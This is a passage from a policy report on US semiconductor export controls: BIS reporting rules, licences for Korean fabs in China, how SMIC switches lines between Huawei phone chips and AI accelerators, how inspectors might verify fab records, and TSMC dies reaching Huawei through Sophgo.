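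Two buildings without a bridge could also share tools if staff drove sealed pods of wafers between them, and Red Flag 27 would not cover those buildings. Patel and colleagues gave two examples of fabs close together, and did not mention a bridge in either case. Pengjin, an unlisted company, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Pensun, another unlisted fab, was being built beside SMIC.

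Some of the other new red flags could help with such neighbours:

- A fab that makes only older chips orders a tool designed for advanced ones.
- A distributor with no factory orders a tool that the maker would normally customise or install for a known user.
- A customer asks for service on a tool that someone altered, after export, for a more advanced use.
- A new customer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a company on the Entity List.

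All of these signs would show up in orders, service requests or personnel records. Inspectors who only mapped the cleanroom would miss most of them. Checking for the first resembles the IAEA's check of a plant's essential equipment against its declared purpose, except that a toolmaker can do it before the equipment arrives.

### Reports on each installed tool

The same rule created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF), which looks more like a declaration. It lets exporters supply certain fabs on the Entity List without applying for a licence each time, provided the fab isn't currently making advanced-node chips. According to *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the only fab that qualified at the start was Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, which BIS had listed because it saw a significant risk that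 the company would start making advanced-node chips.

Exporters can use the exception to send older types of tool. It excludes tools that only advanced fabs need, and a wider group that BIS considers useful for both advanced and older chips. After delivery, the fab may not use the items to make advanced-node chips, or to run, install or repair restricted tools it already owns. Without the ban on repairs, a harmless-looking shipment of parts could keep an advanced tool working.

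The exporter has to report at several points, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.26 License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)* sets out:

| Deadline | What the exporter sends to BIS |
|---|---|
| 45 days before shipment | The user's name and address, a description of the item, its price and the expected shipping date |
| Within 30 days of installing a tool | The user's name and address, a description of the tool and the installation date |
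| 1 February each year | Confirmation that the installed tools are not making advanced-node chips |
| Within one business day of finding out | Notice that the use has changed to advanced-node production |

The yearly confirmations continue for as long as the exporter services the equipment, and for at least five years after the last service. A plain-language notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C72* (2024), lists the same steps. The February 2025 version of the regulation on the BIS website keeps all of them.

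BIS expected the exception to produce about 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 yearly confirmations a year, and few or no notices of a change in use. That is reasonable if everyone complies. But BIS can learn very little from a year without change-of-use notices, because there would also be none if a fab had broken its promise and the exporters had missed it.

The regulation doesn't specify how an exporter should confirm what a tool is making. A service engineer could look at the recipes, if the customer allowed it, or check whether the tool's wear was consistent with older processes. The exporter could also ask the customer for a signed statement. An engineer's inspection and a customer's statement are very different checks, but either might lead to the same one-line confirmation.

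The year between confirmations is also long. Suppose an owner switched a line to advanced chips on 2 February, the day after the exporters confirmed its use, and started 5,000 wafers a month. If production takes three months, the first wafers would be finished in early May, and the line could finish about 45,000 by the next confirmation. An exporter who learned of the switch earlier would have one business day to report it, but the rule does not guarantee that an exporter would learn of it.

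An installation report might not reveal shared production. It gives the fab's address, but the rule doesn't require the exporter to say which bay a tool is in or how that bay connects to the rest of the site. The report would still be accurate if the owner added a bridge to another building a year later.

BIS could, however, compare the advance notices with the installation reports. If an exporter announced a shipment and no installation report followed, officials could ask where the tool was. This would address a weakness described by Patel and colleagues: a buyer could have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it into another fab. The comparison would work less well for spare parts, which don't need an installation report. The rule also sets no deadline for fabs to install delivered tools.

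### Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory fabs in China, and for several years they had a much easier arrangement as validated end-users. Suppliers could ship approved items to their fabs under a general authorisation, without individual licences. BIS created the status in 2007. A committee of officials from several US departments chose the companies, and BIS published the approved sites and items for each. Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, so the programme came closer to an inspection right than the exception for Wuhan Xinxin does.

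After the Biden administration expanded the programme in 2023, the Korean fabs could import most American chipmaking goods, software and technology without a licence. In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security called this a loophole, pointing out that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege, and announced that foreign-owned fabs would lose it. The affected owners were in South Korea and Taiwan, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

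The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) carried out the decision for the Korean companies. Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary and a fab in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel lost validated end-user status on 31 December 2025.

In its place, BIS introduced a fab licence, described in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026), a notice to exporters. The fab obtains the licence through an agent in the United States. It then gives each supplier the licence number and the relevant conditions, and the supplier enters the number when it declares a shipment. The filing system accepts almost every type of item under code C79, but not extreme ultraviolet lithography scanners, the most advanced kind. An individual licence can cover fewer items.

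The licences last a year and limit quantities, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Officials can compare a yearly limit with customs filings, but to set it they must decide what counts as running a fab normally. BIS said that it would license equipment to keep the existing fabs working, but did not intend to license expansion or upgrades.

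This distinction soon became hard for outsiders to follow. In October 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that both companies were upgrading their Chinese fabs. The fabs make NAND, memory that keeps data when the power is off. Manufacturers improve it by stacking more layers of memory cells. Samsung's fab in Xi'an was moving from about 200 layers to 286, and Reuters' sources said it aimed to process 5,000 of the new wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later.

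Samsung replied that it was following US rules and was not expanding capacity or building a new fab. That may well be true, but this could still be the kind of upgrade that BIS had said it would not support. Reuters could not confirm how much of the necessary equipment the US government had licensed. Samsung might have used equipment it already had, bought some from other countries, or received broader permission than BIS's public statement suggested.

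SK Hynix had permission to produce NAND with up to 240 layers at Dalian, according to the same sources. Such a limit would be relatively easy to check without entering the fab, because a laboratory could buy a chip, cut it open and count the layers under an electron microscope. But the laboratory could detect a violation only after the chips reached the market, and it could not tell from this test how many the fab had made.

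US officials pressed SK Hynix on equipment. AsiaOne reported that by November 2026 they had not approved the company's request for tools to fill empty cleanroom space at Dalian, and that the two sides were negotiating a separate licence for 2027 to keep the existing lines running. Executives from Solidigm, the company's American subsidiary, had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. The licence therefore gives the US government a regular chance to ask what a fab plans to do, which the old status didn't provide in the same way.

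The rules are still changing. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that on 17 November 2026 BIS announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS also sharply reduced a fast track for chips handled by approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries. These changes mostly concern chips, while the fab licences and the exception for Wuhan Xinxin concern equipment.

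### Who declares and who checks

The US system collects information that a fab inspector would want, but from different people and with much less access to the plant.

| | IAEA at an enrichment plant | License Exception RFF | Fab licence in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the information? | The state, using the operator's answers | The exporter | The fab when it applies, and suppliers when they ship |
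| What does it cover? | The whole plant, including layout and modes of operation | Shipments, installed tools and their use | Permitted equipment and technology, with quantity limits |
| How often do officials get an update? | Before relevant changes, with a review of the design at least once a year | With each shipment and installation, then yearly | With each shipment, and at each yearly renewal |
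| Do outside inspectors visit? | Yes, including surprise visits | The rule sets no schedule | The public notice sets no schedule |

BIS officials visit some foreign buyers to check on exported goods. In China they need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce, so they can't arrive at a fab unannounced. A visit arranged weeks ahead can confirm that a large tool is still there, but the owner could easily stop running a forbidden recipe before the officials arrive.

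The December 2024 rule comes closer to nuclear accounting in its treatment of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS began to control as a separate product because AI accelerators depend on it. Under License Exception HBM, an exporter can send some less advanced memory stacks to a packaging company in China. Unless that company is headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, it must send the finished packages back. The exporter then counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it shipped.

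If more than 1% of the memory stacks are missing (more than 100 in a shipment of 10,000), the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before sending any more to that packaging company or releasing the packages to the customer. If it can't, it must report the problem to BIS within 60 days. The comparison works because memory stacks can be counted and the exporter gets them back. Etchers stay in the fab, and counting them wouldn't show which wafers they had processed.

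### What officials have caught

The clearest published cases concern companies that bought equipment for someone else. In December 2024, BIS added an SMIC research subsidiary in Shanghai and a chip technology centre in Beijing to the Entity List. They had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components, and BIS saw a risk that these would support advanced-node production at listed companies' fabs. BIS didn't say how it had found out or how much equipment had already arrived.

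In September 2025, BIS also listed GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for an SMIC subsidiary (zhangxinyue, 2025, *U.S. Adds Two Chinese Firms to Export Control List*). They were among 32 additions BIS announced that day, 23 of them in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

These cases show that officials can sometimes trace a purchase back to its real customer, but not that anyone has caught a declared line making forbidden chips by looking at the line itself. Listing a company also doesn't recover equipment it has already passed on.

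The bridge at SMIC is harder to classify. Before December 2024, the two buildings could count as separate facilities under the published guidance, so the bridge alone would not have shown a violation. If SMIC processed restricted wafers with tools imported for making older chips, officials may have missed a breach of the import conditions. Nobody has published the production records that would show whether it did.

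When BIS introduced Red Flag 27, it also tightened its treatment of SMIC. It adopted a presumption that it would refuse licence applications for the parent company, with an exception for items used to make 200 mm wafers in a fab built for that size. Wafer size is a useful dividing line because advanced fabs normally use 300 mm wafers, an inspector can measure the size, and an owner can't change it by loading a different recipe. But inspectors can't tell from wafer size what a 300 mm fab is making, and many ordinary chips also come from 300 mm fabs.

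New companies can also have time to buy equipment before BIS adds them to the Entity List. Patel and colleagues estimated that a network of fabs around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Many companies in the network were not on the list. BIS added several of them, including the memory maker SwaySure, only that December.

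In September 2025, BIS tried to cover the affiliates of listed companies automatically. A few weeks later it suspended that change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Even if the change were in force, it would depend on knowing who owns a company, so two fabs with no formal ownership link could still share tools across a street.

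### Can anyone control a tool after delivery?

Patel and colleagues concluded that the US government should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that "end-use cannot be controlled once equipment is in country". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a similar case to a House of Representatives committee in November 2025. He argued that lists of companies can't keep pace with China's chipmakers, and that only country-wide restrictions on all tools capable of advanced production would be reliable (McGuire, 2025).

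The argument is strong under the current system. The same tool can make both permitted and forbidden chips, and no outside inspector checks which it is making. If the tool never enters the country, nobody has to monitor its use. Country-wide restrictions also remove the advantage of setting up a new company next door.

But Patel and colleagues also claimed that if the US government fully used its powers over American technology, existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". This implies the fabs still depend on foreign parts and service after delivery, so suppliers keep some power over the tools. The December 2024 rule also clarified that software keys, which let customers use or keep using software and hardware, need the same permission as the products they unlock.

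This power is rather blunt, because a replacement part for an etcher works equally well for making phone chips and AI accelerators. Cutting off parts could stop a fab without showing which chip it had been making. To stop only prohibited production, a supplier would need evidence of how the customer used each tool. The critics have shown that the present rules seldom provide this evidence, but no one has tested whether inspectors with cleanroom access and production records could obtain it.

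BIS has defended narrower controls mainly because many tools have legitimate uses. In December 2024 it moved seven types of equipment, including some etching, annealing and cleaning tools, out of its strictest category. It judged that these tools help make advanced-node chips but also have established uses in older production, so they did not justify a licence requirement for all of China. They remained under tighter control for particular companies. BIS acknowledged that targeted rules tend to be more complicated than broad ones, but it wanted to limit the damage to commercial supply chains.

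American toolmakers add that foreign competitors would take their sales. Two members of Congress from California, Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla, wrote to the Commerce Department in 2024 that some companies were at risk of a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues called this absurd, because American toolmakers' revenue and profit margins had held up well during two years of controls. But they accepted that if the United States banned a tool while Japan or the Netherlands kept selling an equivalent, American companies would lose business and the Chinese fab would still get its equipment.

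Broad restrictions also affect companies that nobody has accused of diverting tools. Solidigm had planned to build two fabs in New York, partly with revenue from an expanded Dalian plant. Citing Reuters, Ma (2026) reported in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* that Solidigm gave up its option on the land in December 2026, while the request for Chinese equipment was still pending. The Global Times, the Chinese state-run newspaper that published Ma's report, quoted analysts who argued that the curbs were undermining Washington's own effort to attract chipmakers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but officials in New York also blamed the federal government for failing to remove obstacles to the project.

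## One production line, two products: phone processors and AI accelerators at SMIC

Critics of the US rules argue that nobody can hold a chipmaking tool to its declared use, because the same tool can make both permitted and forbidden chips. The best public example is SMIC's most advanced production, known as 7 nm-class, which makes both the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. If a treaty allowed the phone processors and banned the accelerators, SMIC could probably switch between them without moving any machines.

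### Phones gave way to AI chips

The switch has already happened once, for commercial reasons. In February 2024, Potkin and Zhu reported for Reuters, in *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, that Huawei used one facility to make both its Ascend AI chips and the processors for its Mate 60 phones. Demand for AI chips had soared, so Huawei prioritized Ascend and slowed Mate 60 production. Two of the three sources who described the shared facility said that a low yield (the share of usable chips on each wafer) was also limiting output. Huawei declined to comment, and the sources did not say when the arrangement began.

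The article doesn't name the facility's owner. Fortune (2024) identified SMIC as the maker of Huawei's phone processors. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC's 7 nm-class output included both the Kirin 9000S and the Ascend 910B, and that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main processor die by October 2024.

This evidence doesn't show that the two chips used exactly the same tools, and SMIC may have divided the work differently since. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a newer phone processor, which SMIC made on a later version of its 7 nm-class process. Patel and colleagues reported Ascend dies from both the earlier and later versions.

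During the shortage, some buyers complained online of month-long waits for a Mate 60, and Chinese carmakers delayed deliveries because they could not get enough of a driver-assistance computer that contains an Ascend chip. But buyers couldn't tell from a late phone that SMIC was making accelerators instead, since strong demand or a poor yield would have caused the same delay. The public learned the reason from anonymous sources.

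### How a lot finds its way through the fab

A fab depends on its manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks every lot and directs it to its next step. Suppose a planner wants 25 wafers of a phone processor. The planner selects the product, and the MES attaches that product's process flow to a lot of blank wafers. At this point only a database entry distinguishes them from wafers for an accelerator. The same cycle then repeats hundreds of times:

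1. The MES looks up the lot's next step and the tools qualified to run it.
2. An overhead vehicle carries the lot to one of those tools, or to a storage cabinet called a stocker if they are all busy.
3. The tool reads the identity of the lot and loads the recipe for that step.
4. If the step is lithography, the scanner also loads the reticle for that layer.
5. The tool reports that it has finished, and the MES moves the lot on to the next step.

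A waiting lot doesn't have to be near its next tool. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) describes a "virtual queue", in which the software keeps the lot's place in line while the wafers sit in a stocker. An inspector could count the pods in a stocker but would need the MES to learn where each was going.

When a tool becomes free, the fab has to choose among the lots waiting for it. There can be thousands of candidates, according to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), which tested software for making these choices in a detailed simulation of an industrial fab.

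An idle tool may also be unsuitable for a particular lot. *ReflecSched* (2025) explains that only some of a tool's chambers may have the right gases, power or temperature settings for a recipe. Fabs also reserve some steps for certain machines within a group of similar ones. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the German chipmaker Infineon, used data from a fab with more than 1,000 machines. That fab made more than 100 products, compared with ten in a standard test model.

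At that fab, a visitor who saw a lot enter an etcher would have had more than 100 possible products to choose from.

### What changes with the product

Now suppose the planner orders accelerators on the same process node. Some things in the fab have to change, but most don't.

| Changes with the product | Stays the same |
|---|---|
| The set of reticles | The tools and their positions |
| Exposure settings and some etching and polishing recipes | The overhead rails and stockers |
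| Measurement programs, which set the points to check on each die | Supplies of gas, chemicals, water and power |
| Programs and probes for electrical tests | Most steps in the process flow |

The reticles carry the design. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, counts more than 60 lithography layers in the most advanced chips, so a full set has at least that many reticles. A set probably costs millions of dollars at 7 nm, but it would fit in a cabinet. Recipes change less, and they change mainly because a denser pattern etches and polishes differently from a sparse one.

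Two chips on the same node can also need different numbers of layers. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026) models this as extra loops through the same machines. If an accelerator had two more layers of wiring than a phone processor, its lots would pass through the same bays a few more times, but the bays would look the same.

A product new to the fab needs trial lots, and engineers may spend months improving its yield. SMIC has already done this work for both Kirin and Ascend. It can change the mix of products by starting more lots of one and fewer of the other, so laser scans of the cleanroom before and after the change would probably show no significant difference.

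A prohibited run wouldn't need the whole line either. *The Lithography Loophole*, a report by Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, cites a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for AI accelerators in 2026. At an illustrative 40 usable dies per wafer, Huawei would need 40,000 wafers, or about 31 lots a week.

Phone chip production could hide a large number of accelerators. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If that comes to 30 million a year, and a wafer yields 400 of these smaller chips, the line would use 75,000 wafers a year for Kirin. If SMIC moved a tenth of those wafers to accelerators, at 40 dies per wafer, Huawei would lose 3 million phone chips and gain 300,000 accelerator dies.

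### Moving to another node, or from memory to logic

Other conversions are much harder. A fab that makes 28 nm chips can't produce 7 nm ones just by changing its reticles, because the manufacturing process is different. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reported 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28 nm chip and forecast 80 to 85 for a 7 nm chip, so the fab could finish only about half as many wafers with the same scanners. It would also need more etching and deposition, finer measurements and some new materials. Engineers would have to requalify the tools by running test wafers until the results stay within tight limits.

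The owner would probably need more tools in some bays and might remove others. Inspectors with a good baseline would have a reasonable chance of noticing these changes, though they couldn't rely on the scanners alone. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing a lithography tool designed for 28 nm chips and using it for 7 nm ones. It does this by multi-patterning, which exposes a difficult layer two or more times to print finer details than one pass allows.

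Fedasiuk and Torres want export rules to cover what a scanner can do, based on measurable properties such as how accurately it aligns one layer over another, and to disregard the use the buyer declares. A fab questionnaire could ask for the same information, much as the enrichment questionnaire asks for the highest enrichment a plant could reach.

Converting a memory fab to advanced logic is probably even harder. Memory consists of huge arrays of identical cells, so its makers invest heavily in tools that etch very deep holes and fill them evenly. A logic chip has a less regular pattern and more layers of wiring. The owner could keep many of the tools but would need a different mix of them, a new process and a lot of trial production.

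Even less drastic changes, such as Samsung's reported upgrade at Xi'an, take months. The fastest ramp on record in the mid-2010s was probably TSMC's. McLellan (2016), in *Moore's Law Slowing?*, wrote that TSMC could add 20,000 wafers a month three months in a row, and that no other company could match this.

Chipmakers seldom publish what a conversion costs or how long it takes, so the fab rows in this table are rough judgements. The cascade row uses the Princeton team's estimate.

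| Change | Time | Main cost | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lots of a product the fab already makes | Minutes to order, then two to four months to the first finished wafers | Lost output of the other product | Almost none in the cleanroom |
| A new product on the same node | Weeks for reticles, then trial lots | Design work and reticles | New reticles and trial wafers |
| A more advanced node | Probably many months | Tools, trials and lost production | Tools added or moved |
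| Memory to advanced logic | Probably a year or more | A large share of the cost of a new fab | A different mix of tools |
| Cascades joined in series | Hours or a few days | Labour and some pipe | New connections, unless the plant has suitable valves |

An inspector would notice the expensive conversions in the middle of the table and probably miss the cheapest one. Layout inspection could therefore help confirm that a 28 nm fab or a memory fab hasn't become an advanced logic fab. On a line that already makes 7 nm processors, inspection could confirm little more than the line's capacity.

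A fab can also cross a legal boundary without converting its production line. Patel and colleagues describe how the United States restricted a memory process at the Chinese company CXMT in 2022, then in 2023 adopted a new way of measuring the process's features that put it just outside the controls. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A treaty that defined forbidden production by node name would give fabs a reason to rename their processes too.

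### Months between the order and the chip

Fabs often measure cycle time, the time from a blank wafer to a finished one, in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best fabs at 0.8. At those rates, a chip with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days at an average fab and 64 at the best. SMIC may take longer, because it uses multi-patterning on layers that a competitor could expose once. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC.

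An owner can order a switch from phone processors to AI accelerators in minutes, but the first accelerators would be two to four months away and would then need packaging with high-bandwidth memory. This delay is a major advantage for inspectors compared with enrichment, where a rearranged plant could produce weapons-grade gas within hours of restarting.

The owner could rush some lots. Fabs already do this with "hot lots", which jump the queue to meet urgent deadlines. Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website. If 60% of an 80-day cycle is waiting, a lot that never waited would finish in 32 days. Only a few lots can be rushed at once, since each one makes the others wait longer, but an inspection schedule should still allow for them. Inspectors who visited monthly would find even a 32-day lot in the building at least once.

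Finding a prohibited lot among all the others is harder. The average number of wafers in a fab equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time they stay. With 20,000 wafers started each month and an 80-day cycle, the fab would hold about 53,000 wafers, or 2,100 lots. If the owner quietly switched 5% of new lots to accelerators, the fab would contain 40 prohibited lots after 30 days, less than 2% of the total.

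If inspectors opened 50 pods at random that day, and could recognise an unfinished accelerator, they would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one. After 80 days, when 5% of the lots in the fab would be prohibited, the chance would be about 92%. Cycle time therefore helps inspectors a great deal when they may examine the wafers, but access to the tools alone gives them hardly any of this benefit.

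An owner might also prepare by building accelerators until they were 90% complete and leaving them in a stocker. The last steps would then take about eight days. This resembles stockpiling reactor fuel, for which most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium has already been done. Unlike reactor fuel, which is legal, the unfinished wafers would carry the forbidden design from their first patterned layers, so inspectors who found them wouldn't have to wait for the owner to finish.

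### A change of product every quarter

SMIC tells investors about changes in its product mix every quarter and presents them as good management. In August 2026, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited part of the company's growth to shifting capacity towards chips in short supply. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that revenue from chips for computers and tablets, and from industrial and automotive chips, rose by nearly 40% in one quarter.

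SMIC's fabs were already busy. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), and 97.3% in the third, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The business news outlet Yicai reported that SMIC had made room for urgent orders by cutting back on wafers for its own engineering and research.

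In the same quarter, phones accounted for 14.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue, down from 21.5% a year earlier, while the share from industrial and automotive chips rose from 11.9% to 19.3%. Phone orders were still weak in November, and Zhao said SMIC would give the spare capacity to specialty memory and power-management chips, according to IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026). Some moves from logic to memory are evidently routine, at least for older and simpler kinds of memory.

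These figures cover all of SMIC's fabs and mostly concern chips much older than Kirin or Ascend, so they don't show how quickly the 7 nm-class line changes its mix. They also don't indicate how many accelerators SMIC makes. The company divides all its wafer revenue among phones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industrial and automotive uses, with no category for data centres.

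On the advanced line, the competition is mainly among AI companies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that 7nm capacity limits China's effort to replace Nvidia more than chip design does. A 钛媒体 commentary, *华为43%，寒武11%*, lists Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads and Alibaba's chip unit among the firms waiting for it, along with Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars.

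The commentary gives Huawei 43% of the capacity and equates that share with 15,000 wafers a month, which is only 21% of the 70,000 it gives as the line's target for the end of 2026. Its numbers therefore need caution, but its list of customers is more believable. The list suggests that inspectors at SMIC would have to confirm that a line had stopped making several companies' accelerators while it kept making other chips.

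Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). A shortage would make a secret switch somewhat harder, because the owner would have to take wafers from a customer who was waiting for them. But a state could tell that customer to keep quiet. The owner could also free capacity by cutting its own engineering work, as SMIC did for its urgent orders, and then no customer would go short.

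### What the records would show

When a fab switches a line between phone processors and AI accelerators without changing the cleanroom, it still records detailed data about the switch, because engineers need that data to find out why a wafer failed.

| Record | What an inspector could learn | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Lot history | Each step a lot went through, with the tool, recipe and time | The fab, in its MES |
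| Reticle log | Which reticle a scanner used, and for which lot | The fab, while the mask maker keeps the order and pattern data |
| Recipe versions | When engineers changed the settings, and for which product | The fab |
| Measurement images | The pattern actually on the wafer | The fab |
| Test results | The number of dies on each wafer and how many work | The fab or a test company |

The reticle log and the measurement images would be the most useful records because they are closest to the design. A lot history shows a product code, and the owner decides what that code means. But the images are also among the records the fab's customers would least like to share.

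McLellan wrote in 2016 that TSMC collected more than a million data points a second from its equipment, or over 86 billion a day. Inspectors couldn't read all this data and would have to rely on software to look for patterns.

Nearly all of these records belong to the company under inspection, but other companies hold some related ones. Slides from the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries (2021) show mask suppliers, the wafer fab, and packaging and testing as separate stages. Inspectors could compare the mask maker's orders with the fab's reticle log if the mask maker had no reason to help the fab cheat. This comparison would be weaker at SMIC, which makes masks itself.

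### How an owner could falsify them

No one seems to have published a test of whether a fab could deceive an inspector with false records, so the risks have to be inferred from how the systems work.

The simplest way to hide accelerator production would be to give accelerators the product code of a phone processor. Their lot histories would look almost normal, because the two chips use most of the same tools and steps. The owner would also have to register the accelerator's reticles under the phone chip's name. Inspectors could expose this by choosing a reticle from storage and comparing its pattern with a sealed copy of the declared one, since the log alone would not reveal the substitution.

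Alternatively, the owner could keep the true records and show inspectors an edited copy. The edits would have to agree across the MES, the transport system, the scanners and the measurement tools, which would be difficult by hand but much easier with software that made the same change everywhere. To guard against later editing, the fab could send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of its records every day. If someone then altered an old entry, the records would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal an entry that was false from the start.

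Inspectors could also check whether the totals add up, as Euratom does with uranium at Georges Besse II. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one scanner can make at most about 2.4 million passes over wafers a year, or 200,000 a month. If a 7 nm wafer takes roughly 100 passes, 1,000 undeclared wafers a month would use half of one scanner's maximum. Independent counters on the scanners might detect that much extra work, but not if the owner made 1,000 fewer phone wafers, because the total would stay about the same.

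In that case the line should produce too few phone chips, but the owner could blame a poor yield. Suppose 60% of the line's dies worked and the owner declared 55%. The owner could divert a twelfth of the wafers and still deliver as many phone chips as the declared yield implied. On a line of 20,000 wafers a month, that is almost 1,700 wafers. Inspectors would find such a claim hard to dismiss at SMIC, where Huawei's chips have had yield problems.

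Trial wafers would give similar cover for prohibited production, since fabs make them in irregular numbers and often scrap them. SMIC planned to start more engineering and research wafers in the last quarter of 2026, IT之家 reported, which is normal for a company developing new processes. The owner could label a few prohibited lots as experiments and record them as destroyed. To check that record, inspectors would need to see the scrapped wafers, or choose a lot while it was still in the fab and compare its pattern with the declared product.

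## Chips TSMC made for Huawei through an intermediary, and the physical signs of an AI accelerator

A customer can hide prohibited chips from the fab that makes them, much as a fab's owner could hide them from inspectors. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, reportedly made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei for its Ascend AI accelerators, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying them to Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered matching dies. TSMC had the reticles and the layout of every layer, but a Canadian research firm made the discovery by taking apart a finished accelerator.

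### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's accelerator

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until US restrictions stopped it in 2020. Outsiders generally assumed that SMIC made the next version, the 910B. In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights, a firm that dismantles chips to study them, had found a TSMC die inside a 910B.

Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. The publication doubted that Huawei was innocently using up dies it had bought before the restrictions, because old stock seemed unlikely to supply more than half a million processors in one year.

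That explanation became less likely when the die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which cites Reuters. TSMC also began an internal investigation. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei's product.

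The best-known estimate of how many dies TSMC made comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies for the 910B and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A later press report, which KevinK copied to an industry forum in *TechInsights Teardown*, gave a figure of 2.9 million.

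Nobody has published the production records behind either number. SemiAnalysis separately estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. At 40 usable dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take 50,000 wafers, or 2,000 lots. Huawei would then have paid about $10,000 a wafer, which is a plausible price, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

Huawei could still use the dies long after the shipments stopped. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced its first completed analyses of the newer Ascend 910C, which combines two processor dies. Notebookcheck reported that the teardown again found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis had written that TSMC made the dies in the vast majority of 910B and 910C accelerators. SMIC's share of Ascend production at that time was therefore probably smaller than many people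 had thought.

In January 2025, BIS, the US export control agency, added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. According to Mondaq, one reason was the risk that they would divert chips to Huawei. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. It is unclear whether BIS has imposed one.

### Why TSMC didn't recognise the chip

A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, receives the customer's layout as a file containing billions of shapes. The foundry's software checks whether the fab can print them, for example by measuring the gaps between wires. This check doesn't require anyone to work out what the circuits do or how fast the finished chip will be, and the foundry has traditionally relied on the customer for that information.

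BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes several obstacles to checking the customer's answer. A contract may forbid the foundry from analysing confidential design files. Even when the foundry is allowed to analyse them, it can struggle to judge performance from a file. The customer may also send the dies to another company for packaging, which could build them into a more powerful product.

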